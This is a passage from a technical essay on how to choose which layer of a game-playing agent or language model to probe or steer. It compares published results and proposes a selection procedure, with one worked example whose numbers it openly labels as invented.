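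The training algorithm also affects what a probe's success means. Phasic policy gradient, a variant of PPO, periodically trains the actor's features to predict value, so a value probe that succeeds on such an actor is detecting information that the algorithm was designed to put there.

### Recent measurements in language-model agents

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probed GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, while it navigated mazes written as text. The probe received a cell's coordinates and the activations from the end of the prompt, and predicted whether the cell was a wall, an open space, the agent or the goal. The prompt shows the whole maze, so the model did not have to infer any hidden state, and the probe measures what the model carried forward to the end of the prompt.

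On 11-by-11 mazes, a probe with one hidden layer did better at layer 15 than at layer 7 or 23, though information about the goal was already present at layer 7. The results also depended on when the measurements were taken. After the model had reasoned in writing, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of decoding the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

A linear probe of the map reached 39.1% accuracy on these mazes, compared with 75.7% for the nonlinear one, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. The probe's design could also explain this gap. For any given activations, a linear probe that receives a cell's coordinates as inputs can only divide the maze with straight lines, so each type of cell has to fill one unbroken patch. It could not reproduce scattered walls even if the layer encoded the contents of every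 cell linearly. A separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test.

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-VL-3B through reinforcement learning. This model has a vision encoder that processes images and passes the results to a language model. At 11 points in training, they used probes with one hidden layer to predict simple facts about the picture, such as the number of holes in FrozenLake (a game of crossing a frozen lake) or boxes in Sokoban.

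| Probed layer | FrozenLake | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 66–69% throughout | 21–24% throughout |
| Language model, layer 17 | 80.6%, rising to 91.7% | 47.9%, rising to 63.6% |
| Language model, layer 35 | 80.6%, rising to 85.6% | 46.4%, rising to 60.7% |

After reinforcement learning, the intermediate layer scored higher than the final one in both games. In FrozenLake, its score was already 80.6% before reinforcement learning, which added only about 11 points. The vision encoder's low scores mean that the answer is harder to extract there with a probe, not that the information is missing, since the language model receives the image only through the encoder.

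Depth also predicts only imperfectly how much information a layer discards. Spiridonov and colleagues found that compression predicted this loss more consistently in photograph classifiers. They measured compression as the number of directions needed to account for 98% of the variance in a layer's input, divided by the number of filters. In ResNet50, corresponding layers in four successive blocks have the same shape, but a linear decoder recovered 52%, 85%, 52% and 38% of the variance in their inputs. The second of these layers had less to compress because its input varied in only about half as many directions as the others'.

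### Three simple rules

A researcher could follow a fixed rule and probe the layer with the highest score, the middle layer or the last layer. The table compares the middle-layer and last-layer rules with the results so far.

| Network and property | Best place to read it | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go networks, board patterns | Early layers | Too late | Too late |
| Go networks, terms from comments | Later layers | Probably too early | Closer |
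| Hex network, long-term patterns | Middle layers | Good | Too late |
| Hex network, short-term patterns | Final layers | Too early | Good |
| GPT-OSS-20B, map of the maze | Layer 15 of the three tested | Good | Probably too late |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, holes and boxes | Layer 17 of the two tested | Good | Too late |

Probes of the middle layer do well in the two language models, but each of those studies tested only two or three of the model's layers. In a typical Atari agent, the middle layer is a convolutional layer with thousands of activations. In agents with memory, it may lie below the recurrent layer, where a probe for the ball's velocity would fail even if the agent tracked velocity. The Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues updates its three layers repeatedly, which gives nine places to probe, none of them obviously the middle.

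One advantage of probing the last layer is that a linear probe has the same kind of access to it as the agent's outputs do. But an actor needs only enough information there to choose a move, so if it estimates value earlier in the network, it may have discarded the estimate by then. In a critic, a last-layer probe trained to predict the critic's output could score an R² of 1 without revealing anything new, because that output is already a linear function of the layer.

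Skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers, make both rules less reliable. In a residual network, each block adds its result to what it received:

h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)

Whatever an early block writes into *h* stays there unless a later block cancels it. A visible feature can therefore remain readable up to the last layer even if no later block uses it. For the same reason, the first layer where a probe's score rises is better evidence of where the network computes something than the layer where the score is highest. The uneven profile of the game simulator DIAMOND may also be an effect of connections that carry early features forward.

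Choosing the layer with the highest probe score avoids guessing about depth, but it favours whatever is easiest to read. If the property is visible, a probe on the raw image may score as well as a probe on any layer. If the property correlates with a visible one, this method may pick the layer that best preserves the visible feature. A wide layer's width alone can also raise or lower its probe score.

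The highest of several noisy scores is also too high on average. Suppose ten layers all have a true score of 0.70, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest measured score will then be about 0.73 on average. The bias is smaller in practice, because errors in scores measured on the same games tend to go in the same direction.

Sometimes the choice of layer hardly affects a probe's score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports probes of three language models on PopQA, a factual question set. From three eighths of the network's depth upward, the AUC stayed within 0.01 of its maximum in two models and within 0.03 in the third. Choosing the probe's direction on one set of held-out data and scoring it on another made no substantial difference. When scores vary this little between layers, the highest-scoring layer has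 no special significance.

### A procedure for choosing

The following steps address these problems for a game-playing agent.

1. State whether the target is visible, inferred or a plan. For a visible target, such as the ball's height, no choice of layer will turn a high score into evidence of learning. For an inferred target, such as velocity or value, include layers late enough to have access to the necessary frames. A plan needs labels from the agent's later moves.

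2. Choose the actor or the critic. Plans belong to the actor. Value is expected in the critic, so finding it there mainly checks the method. If the two share layers, a probe of those layers cannot show which of them uses the property.

3. Probe every layer, and the raw observation, at equal probe dimension. One way is to multiply each layer's activations by a fixed random matrix that reduces them to, say, 512 numbers. If the activations vary in no more than 512 directions, this almost certainly loses nothing that a linear probe could read. Otherwise it loses something, so the researcher should try several sizes. Keeping the directions of highest variance, as Cross and colleagues did with 100 per layer, risks dropping a property that a layer encodes faintly.

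4. Rank the layers by their margin over the input and salient-feature baselines. Subtracting the same baseline score from every layer would leave their order unchanged. The baseline therefore has to go into the probe, as in conditional probing. Let *B* contain the salient feature and the prediction of a probe on the raw observation. A layer's margin is what its activations add to the score of *B*.

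5. Pick the layer on one set of episodes and report its margin on another. The second set must not influence the choice of layer, probe size or penalty on large weights.

6. Confirm the result by intervention, with random directions and the salient feature's direction as controls.

The next table illustrates the fourth step with invented numbers. The agent is a Pong actor with four layers. The target is value, measured by the rewards that followed, and the salient feature is which side of the screen the ball is on. Together, this feature and the raw-image probe predict value with an R² of 0.50.

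| Layer | R² of the layer alone | R² with the baselines added | Margin | Margin in an untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Layer 2 has the highest score, but most of that score comes from the ball's side. Layer 3 scores lower than the baselines alone, so a researcher who looked only at the second column would probably dismiss it. It has lost some of the information about the ball's side, as often happens with features that later layers do not use, but it adds the most to what the image already provides. The untrained copy adds almost nothing at the same layer, so training must account for most of the margin.

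Suppose that layer 3 has a margin of 0.15 on new games. This is the figure to report, because the original 0.18 was used to select the layer. The new margin still does not show that the actor estimates value. The distance between the ball and the paddle could produce the same margin, because a linear probe of the image cannot compute that distance. The researcher could add the distance to *B* and repeat the comparison, or edit the game so that distance and value no longer vary together.

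The procedure needs more data than a single probe does, and the margin depends on which features the researcher thought to include. If the profile is flat, reporting a range of layers is better than defending one. If no layer has a clear margin, the researcher should not substitute the layer with the highest score.

### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

The sixth step raises a further question, because the layer that a probe reads best may be a poor place to intervene. A probe's score depends on what the earlier layers have computed, whereas the effect of a push depends on what the later layers do with it. In the last layer of an actor, the effect follows from simple arithmetic. Adding α*v* to the activations changes the score of action *a* by

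α (w_a · v)

where *w_a* contains the output weights for that action. If this change is the same for every action, the action probabilities stay exactly as they were, even if a probe reads a property perfectly along *v*.

The best-known early evidence comes from language models. Researchers had used causal tracing to decide which layers to edit when they wanted to change a fact stored in a model. The method damages the input, then restores the activations at one place to see whether the model's answer recovers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the tracing results were unrelated to how well the edits worked. Tracing is itself an intervention, so even causal evidence about where a model recalls a fact may not identify the best place to change it.

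Later results are less uniform. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that three methods of locating facts agreed closely with one another, but how well they matched the best layers for editing depended on the model. In the Dream model, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing still worked well in layers where the localization scores had already fallen.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares reading and steering in three models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes for emotion worked best at layer 27, while steering worked best at layer 20. The table shows how much several interventions raised the probability, measured by a separate classifier, that the model's text expressed joy.

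| Where the push was applied | Change in probability | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| Layer 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| Layer 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

Wang and colleagues describe a 26-fold gap between probing and steering layers, but this compares four layers with one. The gap between single layers is about sevenfold, and with 30 prompts the two intervals overlap. The best layer for steering fell between 48% and 74% of the network's depth in all three models, while the best layer for probing ranged from 29% to 100%. In one model the order was reversed, with the best layer for probing coming first. The study is decent evidence that the two layers can differ, but weaker evidence of how much.

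Other results are more favourable to using a readability score. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by the distance between activations with and without a behaviour, relative to their spread. Across three language models and a range of behaviours, steering at the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 83% of the improvement possible at the best layer, and trying the top three achieved 97%. This took 5 and 15 steering runs respectively, instead of 110. The steering direction was the difference between the average activations with and without the behaviour. It may matter that the ranking measures how activations change with the behaviour, since a probe's weights can point in a rather different direction.

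In speech models, how well probe accuracy predicted the benefit of steering varied from case to case. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found no correlation between the two for speakers' gender in Whisper, where probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 and the benefit of steering at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64 and the peaks were at layers 13 and 12. Probe accuracy therefore seems useful for deciding which layers to try first, but not for ruling any out.

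Steering at one layer can also fail because later layers undo it. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a language model at a single layer chosen by probe accuracy changed the activations there, but the effect faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output. Arghal and colleagues had a similar result when they copied activations between mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. Copying at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while copying at all layers always did. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly uses separate measures to select one layer for detection and a block of five for steering.

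These failures may not carry over to a simple Pong agent. In a language model, information can bypass an intervention through skip connections or through the activations of other words. A feed-forward agent without skip connections has no such route, so replacing all the activations of any one layer with those from another frame always produces that frame's action probabilities. Whole-layer replacement therefore cannot show which layer matters for a property, and the researcher has to change only the probed direction. In an agent with memory, each new observation can correct the change. Probes could decode plans from all three layers of the Sokoban agent, but steering a box's route worked better at the third layer than at the first.
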